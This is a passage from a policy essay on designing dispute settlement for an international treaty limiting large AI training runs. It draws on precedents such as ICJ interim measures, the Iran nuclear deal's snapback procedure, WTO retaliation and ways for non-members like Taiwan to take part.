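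This would not satisfy a government that makes the complaint China made about Yanai. Most officials come from a country that has some quarrel with Washington or Beijing, and a treaty that excluded all of them would have few candidates left. The right to strike names is a more practical safeguard, because B could remove the people it trusted least but not everyone.

The three neutral members should not be nationals or residents of A, B or C. If A and B were the United States and China, this limit would exclude a large share of the world's AI specialists, including a French engineer who lives in California. Canada, Britain, France, Japan, India and Singapore would still have suitable people. A and B could also appoint nationals who know the technology well to their own seats.

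### Choosing technical experts

At least one of the neutral members should understand how companies train large models. The Law of the Sea Convention provides for a similar need through "special arbitration", in which specialists rather than lawyers decide disputes about fisheries, pollution, marine research or navigation. Under the United Nations' *Annex VIII. Special Arbitration*, each side names two of the five members, preferably from lists of experts kept by specialised agencies, such as the Food and Agriculture Organization for fisheries. No state has used the procedure. One likely reason is that it normally applies only if both states have chosen it, whereas Annex VII arbitration applies by default.

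The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan instead mixes professions, reserving one of the seven seats on its court of arbitration for an engineer. If the two countries cannot agree on the engineer, the head of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or of Imperial College London can choose one. The court can also work with empty seats. When India boycotted a case brought by Pakistan, the court sat without India's two arbitrators and ruled in 2023 that it could proceed.

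An AI tribunal could reserve a neutral seat for a computing specialist in the same way. For harder technical questions, it could follow Article 289 of the Law of the Sea Convention, which lets a court choose two or more experts to sit with it without voting. Both governments should be able to comment on the experts' advice about the machines in C. Otherwise, the tribunal might decide the case on an opinion that neither government had a chance to answer.

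It is less clear who should keep the list. AI has no equivalent of the Food and Agriculture Organization to do this. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections, so the United States might distrust any names the panel put forward. National academies of science in several countries could each nominate a few people, which would at least spread influence over the list.

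### Ties to AI companies

Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid than in a dispute over fishing. The people who know most about large training runs have usually worked for the few companies that carry them out, and many own shares in those companies. University researchers often depend on the same companies for grants or free computing. Excluding everyone with a past connection to these companies would leave a tribunal with no direct experience of large training runs.

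The treaty could require candidates to disclose all such ties but disqualify them only for some. Nobody should sit if they work, or have worked in the past three years, for the company running the cluster, its chip supplier or one of its competitors. Competitors matter because an engineer from a laboratory in A might gain if the tribunal shut down a rival from B. Direct shareholdings and current research funding should also disqualify a candidate, but holding NVIDIA shares through a pension fund should not. These limits should also apply to the arbitrators whom A and B name for themselves. Close family ties should count too, because a spouse's shares can be as awkward as the nationality of Pinto's wife was.

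Arbitrators' publicly stated opinions are a less obvious problem. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people, including researchers, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Russia has successfully challenged two arbitrators over a scholarly declaration, and B would surely try the same against anyone who had signed the superintelligence statement. The treaty should say that general views on AI risk do not disqualify an arbitrator, but that public statements about whether A or B has complied do. Otherwise B could exclude many of the best-informed candidates, and A could exclude those who had publicly opposed a ban.

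The appointing authority should decide these challenges, rather than the remaining arbitrators, since A and B may have appointed two of them. It should also set a short deadline for raising challenges, so that B could not wait until just before the hearing to object to something it had known for months.

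## Deadlines, interim measures and remedies

Even a tribunal that fills all its seats on time can decide too late, because a training run can finish within days and leave the developer with a model it can copy and hide. An AI treaty therefore needs deadlines, ways to stop a suspicious run before a ruling, and remedies that are still useful after the run has ended.

### Six days

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster a member could leave unmonitored, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than the 16-bit kind, and achieve 50% of their peak speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The cluster in C has 2,000 chips, so on the same assumptions it would need:

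730 days × 16 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 5.8 days

With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, it would need about two weeks. The MIRI draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so B could not stay under the limit by using lower precision. Drafters should plan for the shorter time.

Under the draft, B has five days to answer A's complaint. If the run began when A sent its notice, the cluster would have done 86% of the permitted computing by that deadline. The ceiling for further training of an existing model is one-tenth as high, and the cluster would pass it in 14 hours, before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging the notice.

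The run would probably have started before A noticed anything. Scher and colleagues think it is fairly easy to find a data centre with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000. No deadline for replies can reliably keep a cluster of 2,000 chips from crossing the limit. A fast procedure can only reduce how far the run goes past the limit and how widely the model spreads.

That is still worth doing, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the scale at which they expect danger. At the faster speed, the cluster would take about two months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the level of GPT-4 and its first rivals, and more than a year and a half to reach 10²⁶. With 2025 algorithms, a procedure that took a few weeks might be tolerable, but one that took years would not. Better algorithms or a bigger cluster would shorten the tolerable delay.

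### How long cases take

International cases usually take years. The table shows how much computing the cluster could do during several of them, at the faster speed.

| Procedure | Time from first filing to decision | Multiples of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice: Nicaragua v. United States | 2 years 3 months | about 140 |
| International Court of Justice: Australia v. Japan, on whaling | 3 years 10 months | about 240 |
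| Arbitration: South China Sea | 3 years 6 months | about 220 |
| WTO: EU v. Colombia on frozen fries, including the interim appeal | 3 years 1 month | about 190 |

Other cases have taken longer. Bosnia waited almost 14 years for a judgment in its genocide case against Serbia. The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019, and hearings on the substance of the case did not open until January 2026.

Written arguments and preliminary disputes over jurisdiction take up much of this time, and governments often ask for longer to prepare their arguments. The WTO aims to finish a case in about a year, or 15 months if there is an appeal, but it often takes longer. Its interim appeal arbitrators have done better, taking 76 days in the frozen fries case and 90 in the case about Chinese court orders.

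Judges can also answer a narrow legal question quickly. In March 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate a dispute over closing the Palestinian mission in New York. The court answered in eight weeks. It could probably decide as quickly whether "training" covers a disputed kind of computing. A factual dispute, such as what had happened inside a building in C, would probably take longer.

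### Interim measures

Courts deal with the delay by ordering interim measures, which preserve the position of the disputing states until the final decision. At the International Court of Justice, a request for them takes priority over all other cases. The state asking must satisfy five conditions:

- The court appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction.
- The rights the state claims are plausible.
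- The measures it wants would protect those rights.
- Without them, the rights could suffer harm that no later judgment could repair.
- The harm could happen before the final judgment.

A 2025 post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that the court has begun to choose among these conditions instead of working through them in sequence, which makes its orders harder to predict.

A could show irreparable harm fairly easily, since nobody can recall a model once its developer has copied it. A could also easily show urgency, unless the run had clearly finished. Jurisdiction is the hard condition, because without B's consent A can get neither an interim order nor a judgment.

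The court has taken widely varying amounts of time to issue orders. According to the dates in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025), Ukraine waited 18 days for an order against Russia in 2022, while The Gambia had earlier waited 73 days for one against Myanmar. South Africa obtained its first order against Israel in 28 days. The cluster could do about three times the permitted computing in 18 days and more than twelve times in 73 days.

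The fastest order took about a day. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. He had been convicted in 1984, but the American authorities did not formally tell him of his right to consular help until December 1998. The court issued an order the next day without a hearing, but Arizona executed him the same day. In its 2001 judgment the court settled a long argument by holding that its interim orders are legally binding.

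Garay and colleagues cite an estimate that states have complied with the International Court of Justice's interim orders around 50% of the time, and that compliance has fallen recently as the court has taken on more contentious cases. Compliance with final judgments has been higher. One study they cite found full compliance with 80% of judgments from 1946 to 1987 and 60% from then until 2004. The comparison is somewhat unfair because interim orders often tell a government to stop fighting a war, while many judgments settle a boundary that both sides wanted settled. An order to shut down a secret AI project would be much more like an order to stop a war.

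States comply more reliably with orders to report. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), they have always filed a report on their compliance when the court ordered one. In January 2026 the court published twelve such reports from Myanmar, nearly 1,600 pages in all. Since 2 February, an amended rule has required the court to publish such reports unless a state objects and the court agrees to withhold them. A state's report may be false, and Myanmar largely ignored the order it was reporting on. But B would have to put its account of the chips on record, where engineers and whistleblowers could compare it with what they know.

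An interim order can also prove mistaken. The court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, then found in 2024 that it lacked jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims, as *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* points out. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* concludes that the suspension order had probably lapsed, but that a separate order not to aggravate the dispute probably had not. If the same happened in A's case, B could switch the cluster back on years before anyone decided whether the run was legal.

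### An emergency judge

If A's case goes to arbitration, appointing the tribunal can take months, so another body also has to be able to order interim measures until then. The Law of the Sea Convention gives this power to the standing tribunal in Hamburg. In October 2013 the Netherlands asked it to order the release of the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized during an oil protest. The tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and its crew 32 days after the request. Russia boycotted the hearing and denied that the tribunal had jurisdiction, but it let the crew go home that winter and released the ship in June 2014.

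Commercial arbitration is faster. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce aims to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, who then normally has five days to decide. Companies accept this because the order is temporary and the full tribunal can change it. An AI treaty could likewise provide for a few arbitrators on call, including a computing specialist. Even then, an order on day six might arrive just after the cluster had passed the limit, so the most basic protections should start automatically when A files its complaint.

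### What the order could require

B's first duty should be to preserve evidence. The ICJ's first order against Israel included this duty, and at most two of the 17 judges opposed any one of its measures, as Alexianu (2024) notes in *Why the ICJ’s Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn’t Immediately Comply*. For B's company, the duty would cover computer logs, electricity records, purchase orders and saved versions of the model. The order against B could also forbid the company to move the chips, or to copy, release or use the model.

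The arbitrator could then limit what the chips do. The MIRI draft already contains most of the necessary powers, but it gives them to the treaty's own institutions and mostly for facilities that members have declared. The technical staff can pause a declared run that shows worrying capabilities. Hardware must be powered off if they cannot verify what it is doing, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that it stays off.

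The draft also lets the technical staff limit the speed of the connections between chips, which can make a full shutdown unnecessary. Large-scale training needs much faster connections than serving customers does, at least with the methods of 2025, so slower connections could stop a training run while leaving a genuine service running. This would suit a case in which B claims that the chips only run finished models, because the company would lose little if the claim were true.

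The November version adds a remote switch that would let the executive council disable chips whose use it cannot verify. In principle, the council could disable chips in C without anyone entering the building. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and B's company would be unlikely to submit undeclared chips for modification.

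Without such a switch, the order depends on B. B can tell its company to power down the cluster and send A the logs, and the company's staff can do both from abroad. Confirming that the machines are off is harder. Unless C lets inspectors in, A would have to rely on the electricity supplier's records or satellite heat readings, and the cluster's 1.4 megawatts would be hard to distinguish from the power used by other equipment in a large data centre. Nobody could confirm from outside that the company had not already copied the model.

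A mistaken shutdown would not be enormously expensive. The chips are worth about $62 million at 2025 prices. If they last four years, each idle month wastes about $1.3 million of their value, and lost customers would add to that. A could be required to provide a guarantee for these costs. The Hamburg tribunal required a €3.6 million guarantee from the Netherlands in the *Arctic Sunrise* case, though as a condition for releasing a ship rather than for stopping an activity. Poor members might need help with the guarantee, or interim measures would in effect be available only to rich ones.

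### The Iran deal's ladder

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), had one of the most ambitious timetables that great powers have accepted in a security agreement. Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of UN, US and EU sanctions. UN Security Council *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and gave legal force to the last step of its dispute procedure.

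| Step | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 days | Officials from all the participants try to resolve the complaint |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both at once | 15 days | Ministers negotiate; the board gives a non-binding opinion |
| Joint Commission again | 5 days | Officials consider the board's opinion |
| Security Council | 30 days | The old sanctions return unless the council votes to keep them lifted |

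The full dispute process took 65 days. The commission had to meet within a week of a request, or within three days if a participant called the matter urgent, according to *Joint Commission*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Participants could extend either 15-day period only by consensus, so in theory Iran could not drag out the talks alone.

The advisory board had three members. Each side of the dispute appointed one, and the third had to be independent, but the deal did not say who would choose the third member if the two sides disagreed. Either side could ask for the board. Its 15 days would be very little time for outsiders to understand an enrichment plant or a training run, but the board only had to give an opinion, which the Security Council said it would take into account.

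After 35 days, an unsatisfied complainant could stop honouring some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", or do both. The complainant alone decided whether the problem met that description. Once notified, the council had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the council's president had to. Unless the resolution passed within 30 days of the notice, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force.

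Russia or China could normally have blocked new sanctions on Iran, but this mechanism, which diplomats called "snapback", let the United States, Britain or France restore the old ones by vetoing the resolution that kept them lifted. Contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions returned would not be penalised, provided the business complied with the deal. The complainant could cancel the process by reporting that the issue was resolved. Iran warned that it would treat returning sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal.

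### Two attempts to use it

Britain, France and Germany began the procedure on 14 January 2020, after Iran had exceeded several of the deal's limits. Because they wanted to save the deal, the 15-day discussion period soon became an obstacle. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the period was extended on 23 January and then indefinitely on 4 February. The consensus rule stopped any one state from delaying the process alone, but it allowed a delay when all the participants agreed.

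The United States, which had left the deal in May 2018, tried to skip to the last step on 20 August 2020 by notifying the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. It argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it by name as a participant. The resolution does list it, and has no procedure for removing a state that leaves. Opponents replied that a state that had publicly ended its participation could hardly still be a participant. Thirteen of the council's 15 members opposed the move, and the council's president declined to put a resolution to the vote. Washington announced on 19 September that the sanctions were back. Almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

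On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, sent their own notice. They offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four of the council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and nine voted against. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also won only four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September, 31 days after the notice.

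Iran, Russia and China said that the notice was invalid. They argued that the three European states had broken their own commitments by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits, and had not completed the earlier steps of the dispute process. The European states pointed to the complaint of January 2020 and the years of talks that followed. On 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 would have expired if the sanctions had not returned, Iran, Russia and China declared that the resolution had ended. Western governments applied the restored sanctions, while Russia and China refused to recognise them.

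No friend of Iran could veto the automatic step, as its drafters intended. But the drafters left open who counted as a participant, when the earlier steps were complete and who would decide whether a notice was valid. In an AI treaty, a neutral official such as the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration could check a notice against a short list of formal requirements. The treaty should also make clear that a state loses the right to trigger penalties when it leaves.

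### Comparing the final remedies

If a council or tribunal eventually finds that B broke the treaty, it has several possible remedies. All of them depend on someone's cooperation.

| Remedy | Who must act | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Added monitoring | The council orders it and B admits the monitors | The United States or China, under the November version of the MIRI draft; C, for its own territory |
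| Surrender of hardware | The council orders it and B takes the chips from its company | The same states; C can also keep the chips from leaving |
| Suspension of rights | The council or the conference of members votes for it | Under chemical weapons rules, more than a third of the members voting |
| Authorised retaliation | The treaty body permits it and A carries it out | Under WTO rules nobody, once a ruling is final |
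| Referral to the Security Council | Nine of its 15 members vote for measures | Any of the five permanent members |

Added monitoring is the mildest remedy and the one B is most likely to accept. It would make a second run harder to hide. Surrender of hardware would remove the chips, which B could replace for about $62 million if it could find a seller. Neither remedy would affect the model B already has. The MIRI draft's list of consequences does not include deleting a model, though the list is open-ended. A tribunal could order deletion but could not check that no copy survived.

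Suspending B's vote would probably do it no more harm than the same penalty did Syria in the chemical weapons organisation. Suspending its trading privileges would hurt more. Under the MIRI draft, members can normally expect approval when they buy AI chips from one another, and B could lose that advantage until it complied.

The WTO has the best-developed system of authorised retaliation. If a losing state does not change its policy within a reasonable time, the winner can ask permission to suspend trade benefits of equal value. The WTO grants permission unless every member, including the winner, agrees to refuse it. Arbitrators can settle the amount if the loser disputes it. But the winner needs something to withhold. In the online gambling case, arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate against the United States for $21 million a year, and more than a decade later Antigua had still not done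 so. The Netherlands would be better placed under an AI treaty, because it could stop ASML from servicing B's chipmaking machines.

WTO retaliation also applies only to the future. It pressures a state to drop an illegal tariff but does not punish it for having had one. That makes less sense for a single training run, because B might have finished the run by the time of the ruling. An AI treaty would need penalties that lasted for a fixed period or until B accepted monitoring.

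The Security Council is the usual last resort for enforcement, but it is a poor one. The UN Charter lets it enforce judgments of the International Court of Justice, but Garay and colleagues note that it has never done so. In October 1986, Nicaragua asked the council to help enforce its judgment against the United States, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Under an AI treaty, the council could act only against a state that had no veto and was not protected by a state with one.

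To get round the veto, Garay and colleagues argue that every state has a legal interest in seeing the court's judgments obeyed, so states outside a case could also take countermeasures against the loser. These are peaceful acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade commitment. If A won in court, Japan and the Netherlands could then join it in putting pressure on B. Garay and colleagues acknowledge objections that this could cause chaos and would favour powerful states. The court itself has not gone this far, and drafters should not rely on the argument. Drafters could get the same result by writing into the treaty that any member may suspend chip sales to a member that defies a final ruling.

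### Automatic penalties and mistaken evidence

An automatic penalty is attractive because the accused state's friends cannot block it, but it may hit an innocent state. In July 1993 the United States claimed to have intelligence that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. The ship waited at sea for weeks until Saudi Arabia let it dock at Dammam, where Saudi and Chinese officials searched it with American advisers present and found no such chemicals. The United States said it had acted in good faith and refused to apologise, and Chinese officials still bring up the case.

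Even quite accurate monitoring would produce many false accusations if cheating were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centres are breaking the treaty. A method that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce nine correct accusations and about ten false ones. Automatic sanctions on every accused state would then punish more innocent states than guilty ones.

A treaty can reduce the harm by making only reversible measures automatic. A's notice could immediately oblige B to preserve its logs and leave the chips where they are, which would place almost no burden on an innocent company. If the technical staff certified within two days that A's evidence was credible, B would have to slow the connections between the chips or power them down. The shutdown would end after 30 days unless an arbitrator extended it, and A would pay for the idle time if the accusation failed.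 Surrender of hardware, long-term sanctions and anything more forceful would have to wait for a finding on the evidence.

A determined government could still finish a six-day run, but within a week the other members would have some evidence, either records from B or its refusal to provide them. Limiting how many shutdowns a member could request each year would discourage A from using the procedure to hold back B's companies.

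The United States and China may reject even this much. Under the Iran deal, only Iran faced the automatic return of UN sanctions, and the two countries, like the other permanent members of the Security Council, faced no comparable risk. Under an AI treaty, they would have to let a rival's complaint trigger the shutdown of some of their own companies' chips. They might agree if the measure applied only to undeclared clusters, since a government that complied with the treaty would have none.

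## Non-members that agree to take part

C has no duty to answer A's accusation, but it may have good reasons to. Only C's government can open the building, and it may want to clear its name before members cut off its chip supply. A state can accept a treaty's procedure for a single dispute without joining the treaty, and governments have done so since the 1920s.

### Invitations from the League and the UN

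*The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, reproduced by the US State Department, covers disputes between a member and a non-member in Article 17. The League, the UN's predecessor, had to invite the non-member to accept the obligations of membership for that dispute alone, on conditions its Council thought just. A non-member that accepted had to submit the dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, and could not go to war in the meantime. In return, members promised not to go to war with it if it followed a recommendation agreed on by the whole Council, apart from the disputing states.

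The Council had to begin an inquiry as soon as the invitation went out. A non-member that refused the invitation and then went to war against a member faced the same sanctions as a member would have.

Finland took part on these terms in 1920, before it joined the League, in its dispute with Sweden over the Åland Islands. The Council heard the case and decided in 1921 that the islands should stay Finnish. In return, Finland had to guarantee the islanders' Swedish language and local self-government. Soviet Russia refused a similar invitation in the Eastern Carelia dispute.

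The UN Charter's shorter rule, Article 35(2), lets a non-member bring its own dispute to the Security Council or the General Assembly if it first accepts the Charter's duties of peaceful settlement for that dispute. Hyderabad, a princely state that had not joined India at independence, used this rule in August 1948 to complain of Indian threats. India replied that Hyderabad was not a state and had no right to complain. Indian troops invaded on 13 September. The council held its first meeting on the complaint three days later, and Hyderabad surrendered almost at once, before the council had reached a decision.

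C is almost certainly a UN member, so it doesn't need Article 35(2) to reach the Security Council. The rule is more useful as a model for the AI treaty's own council, where C would be an outsider.

### Access to the International Court of Justice

States outside the UN do not automatically have access to the International Court of Justice. Article 35(2) of the court's Statute leaves the terms of access to the Security Council, which set them in *Resolution 9* of October 1946. A non-member state must deposit a declaration with the court's registrar in which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, promises to comply with the court's decisions in good faith and takes on a UN member's duty to obey judgments.

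The declaration can be "particular", covering only disputes that have already arisen, or "general", covering future disputes as well. A general declaration can be limited to one class of dispute. An outsider that accepts compulsory jurisdiction in this declaration cannot rely on it against UN members that have also accepted compulsory jurisdiction, unless those members explicitly agree. The outsider can therefore open itself to lawsuits without gaining an equal right to sue.

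Italy, which did not join the UN until 1955, made a particular declaration in 1953 so that it could sue Britain, France and the United States in the *Monetary Gold* case. It claimed gold that German forces had taken from Rome during the war. The court declined to decide the claim because it depended on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented. West Germany made a general declaration, and in 1969, four years before it joined the UN, it won a ruling that led to a larger share of the North Sea seabed.

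### Consent after a claim

A state can also file its claim first and hope that the other state agrees to answer it. Albania, then outside the UN, consented in this way to Britain's claim over the mines in the Corfu Channel. In January 1947 it accepted a UN member's obligations for that dispute so that it could take part in the Security Council's discussion as a non-voting participant. The Council recommended that both governments take the dispute to court, and in May Britain filed a claim alone. Albania wrote that Britain should have agreed terms with it first, but that it was willing to appear despite "this irregularity".

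Five months after sending its letter to the Court, Albania argued that Britain's claim was inadmissible. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1948) held that the letter amounted to voluntary consent, and that the two governments could consent in separate steps. Albania had gained the right to appoint a judge for the case, and it had stated that its consent set no precedent. It lost the case, owed Britain about £844,000, and did not settle the debt until the 1990s. A government that only wants to explain its position should therefore choose its words carefully, and a treaty should define exactly what counts as consent.

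France was more careful about what it consented to when Djibouti sued it in 2006 for refusing to hand over a judicial file. In an opinion attached to the International Court of Justice's 2008 judgment, Judge Tomka noted that Djibouti was counting on consent that France had not yet given. Under rules in force since 1978, the court does not act on such a claim until the other state consents. France consented after seven months, but only "strictly within the limits of the claims", according to the text on WorldCourts.

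The judges found that France had failed to give Djibouti proper reasons for refusing. Because of this limit, however, they would not consider arrest warrants that a French court had issued after Djibouti sued. In its summary of *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)*, the court describes this as only the second such case it had to rule on. A could sue C in the same way, but a seven-month wait for an answer would be far too long.

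### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, gives non-members less control over what they consent to. Under Article 12(3), a non-member can accept the court's jurisdiction over "the crime in question" by lodging a declaration. It must then cooperate fully with the court. The court's rules extend the declaration to all relevant crimes in the same situation, so a government cannot accept jurisdiction only over its enemies.

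During a civil war in 2003, President Laurent Gbagbo's government in Côte d'Ivoire lodged a declaration accepting the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction because it wanted the court to investigate rebels. The declaration gave the country access to the court but also obliged it to cooperate in later investigations. The judges held that the declaration also covered violence after the 2010 election, and they put Gbagbo himself on trial. They acquitted him in 2019, after he had spent more than seven years in custody.

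The court tries individuals, so it could not hear a case between A and C. Its rule on scope would still suit an AI treaty. Without such a rule, C might accept an inquiry into who bought the chips but refuse one into what its own officials knew.

### What the MIRI draft offers C

The MIRI draft contains none of these routes. Its executive council can ask non-members for information when it considers a challenge inspection, but C can ignore the request. The draft sets no deadline for C's reply and does not entitle C to see the accusation or to speak before the council decides. C also cannot bring a complaint of its own.

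C might also hesitate to answer because the United States and China would both get any floor plans or customer lists in its reply. The November version requires the treaty's technical staff to protect commercial and state secrets, but Scher and colleagues also have the staff share everything with those two governments.

C has no voice in the procedure, but the draft allows members to carry out Protective Actions on its territory. It also encourages members to help one another detect dangerous AI work in non-members. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but it can wait until security permits. C might therefore learn what the accusation was only after an attack on the building. The council would not have to hear C when it later reviewed the attack.

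This may be an oversight. The notes in If Anyone Builds It say that the drafters are not well versed in international law and offer the draft as an illustration. The gap is still serious, because if A has mistaken an ordinary data centre for a secret training site, C is the government best placed to show the mistake.

### Taiwan

Taiwan could not use most of the existing routes, because they are open only to states, and only about a dozen governments recognise it as one. Applying anyway could lead to years of argument over its status. In 2018, for example, Palestine, which the United States does not recognise as a state, made a declaration under Resolution 9 and sued the United States for moving its embassy to Jerusalem. The court asked for arguments on its jurisdiction first, and years later it had still not held a hearing.

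Scher and colleagues put Taiwan's TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%, yet their draft has no rule for a place whose statehood is disputed. It presumes that members will refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to "entities outside a Party State". Article I of the September version goes further and allows only members to own AI chip factories.

Treating Taiwan as outside every member state could not work, because ASML could not normally supply TSMC and the September version would forbid TSMC from owning its factories. Treating Taiwan as part of China could not work either, because China would have to ensure that companies it does not control obeyed the treaty.

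Any customs territory that fully controls its own foreign trade can join the World Trade Organization, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined in January 2002, weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". It can sue and be sued like any other member, and in 2016 it won most of a case against Canada over duties on steel pipe.

Annex I of a 2000 convention on tuna and other migratory fish in the western and central Pacific lets a "fishing entity" agree in writing to follow the convention's rules. If talks fail to settle a dispute that involves a fishing entity, any side can demand binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Taiwan takes part as a fishing entity under the name Chinese Taipei, and China is a member. There is no known arbitration under this clause, so it is untested in a serious dispute.

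Inspections in Taiwan are possible as well. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades, although Taiwan is not a member. The agency does this partly under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States, and it describes its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental.

An AI treaty could combine these arrangements. It could define a "chipmaking entity" as any authority that fully controls the production and export of advanced chips in its territory, and let such an entity accept the treaty's duties in writing. Disputes would go to arbitration, and inspectors would count the chips leaving each factory. Taiwan would need an exception to the rule that all information goes to Beijing. The exception could let China see the counts but not TSMC's production methods.

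China's agreement would depend on politics as well as wording. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a government that Beijing distrusted. China may also object that a treaty about superintelligence concerns security, unlike one about trade or fishing. But if China refused every formula for including Taiwan, most of the world's advanced chip production would fall outside a treaty meant to limit China's rivals as well as China.

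### A clause for C

The table sets out a possible clause for C, with the closest model for each term. The clause is written for the five-member tribunal proposed earlier for A's case against B.

| Term | What the clause would provide | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | C accepts arbitration for one named dispute, on its own initiative or within three days of an invitation, and cannot withdraw until the case ends | Resolution 9 |
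| Scope | The tribunal can judge all three states' conduct connected with the site, including later events; C does not become a member | Rome Statute |
| Reciprocity | A and B owe C the same duties in the case as C owes them, and C can bring related claims against either | League Covenant |
| Seat | C names one arbitrator and the appointing authority adds a fourth neutral member, making seven | Albania's judge in the Corfu case |
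| Costs | C pays its own lawyers and a share of the tribunal's costs, according to its means | Statute of the International Court of Justice |
| Secrets | Inspectors report only to the tribunal or its confidentiality adviser, who release no more than the case requires | Outer space arbitration rules |
| Inspection | C admits inspectors within 24 hours, preserves chips and records, and obeys interim measures | MIRI draft |
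| Standstill | Members take no sanctions or Protective Actions over the site while C complies and the training chips stay off | League Covenant |

A and B would also have to consent to a case with a non-member, which they could do in the treaty when they join. With C's consent, the tribunal could then decide whether C had broken the duties it had accepted, so the obstacle that stopped Italy's case would not arise.

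C must also specify in the declaration which duties it accepts, because it never promised to limit training and the tribunal cannot hold it to duties it has not accepted. C could agree to stop any forbidden training run at the site from the date of the declaration, and to answer questions about what happened there earlier. If the tribunal found that a run had taken place before that date, it could order C to secure the chips and the model, but it could not find C in breach for allowing the run.

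C would probably want France's narrow form of consent, which left out events after the claim. That would be unwise here, because the company could move the chips or copy the model during the case. A broader scope would also protect C, because C could complain if A sabotaged the building after the inspectors arrived.

Of these terms, A and B would most dislike C's right to bring claims. The United States, for instance, might have to defend its spying or its chip controls against a country that had made none of the treaty's promises. Limiting C's claims to treatment connected with the site should keep the risk tolerable. If members still refused, C could have a right to be heard but not to sue, though it would then have less reason to admit inspectors.

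The share of costs is easier to settle. A state that uses the procedure once should pay for that case, as the International Court of Justice can require of outsiders. When the UN considered terms for Switzerland, a committee noted that states that join the court's Statute without joining the UN should make a general contribution rather than pay for each case, according to Refworld's *Conditions on which Switzerland may become a Party*. As a permanent participant in an AI treaty, Taiwan should also make a general contribution.

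Fixing the terms of inspection in advance could save months. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it asked the UN in March 2013 to investigate an alleged chemical attack near Aleppo. The UN and Syria then argued over which sites the inspectors could visit, and the team did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, a much larger attack struck the suburb of Ghouta. The inspectors confirmed that the weapon was sarin, but they had no mandate to say who had used it.

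To save more time, the treaty could copy the League's practice of starting the inquiry as soon as the invitation goes out. The technical staff would begin with purchase records in B and could move on to the building once C deposited its declaration.

### Whether the clause rewards staying out

Members may object that C would get a fair hearing without sharing the treaty's burdens. It would not have to report its chips, move them into monitored buildings or help pay for the inspectors. It could also accept the procedure only when it expected to win. If enough governments preferred this arrangement to membership, the treaty would lose the inspections and chip records that make cheating hard to hide.

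The objection is strongest when C can wait for a dispute before deciding whether to take part. Members could prevent this by requiring non-members to make a declaration before they can buy advanced chips. The declaration would cover every future dispute about those chips, as Resolution 9 allows for a class of disputes. The buyer would also have to accept inspections for as long as the chips worked. C would then have to commit itself before it knew which case it might face.

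Nuclear suppliers have imposed similar conditions for decades. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but each has accepted international inspections of particular reactors or materials that it bought abroad. These inspections do not cover the rest of the country's nuclear programme.

India also shows the risk of accepting partial inspection. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell to it again, after a partial ban of more than three decades, and India undertook to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. It kept the other eight and its weapons programme outside the inspections. Critics said the deal rewarded a country for staying out of the treaty and building nuclear weapons. Supporters answered that inspectors would see more than before. Both were right, but an AI treaty should not accept the same bargain and should require a non-member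 that buys chips from members to declare every large cluster on its territory, including those it already had.

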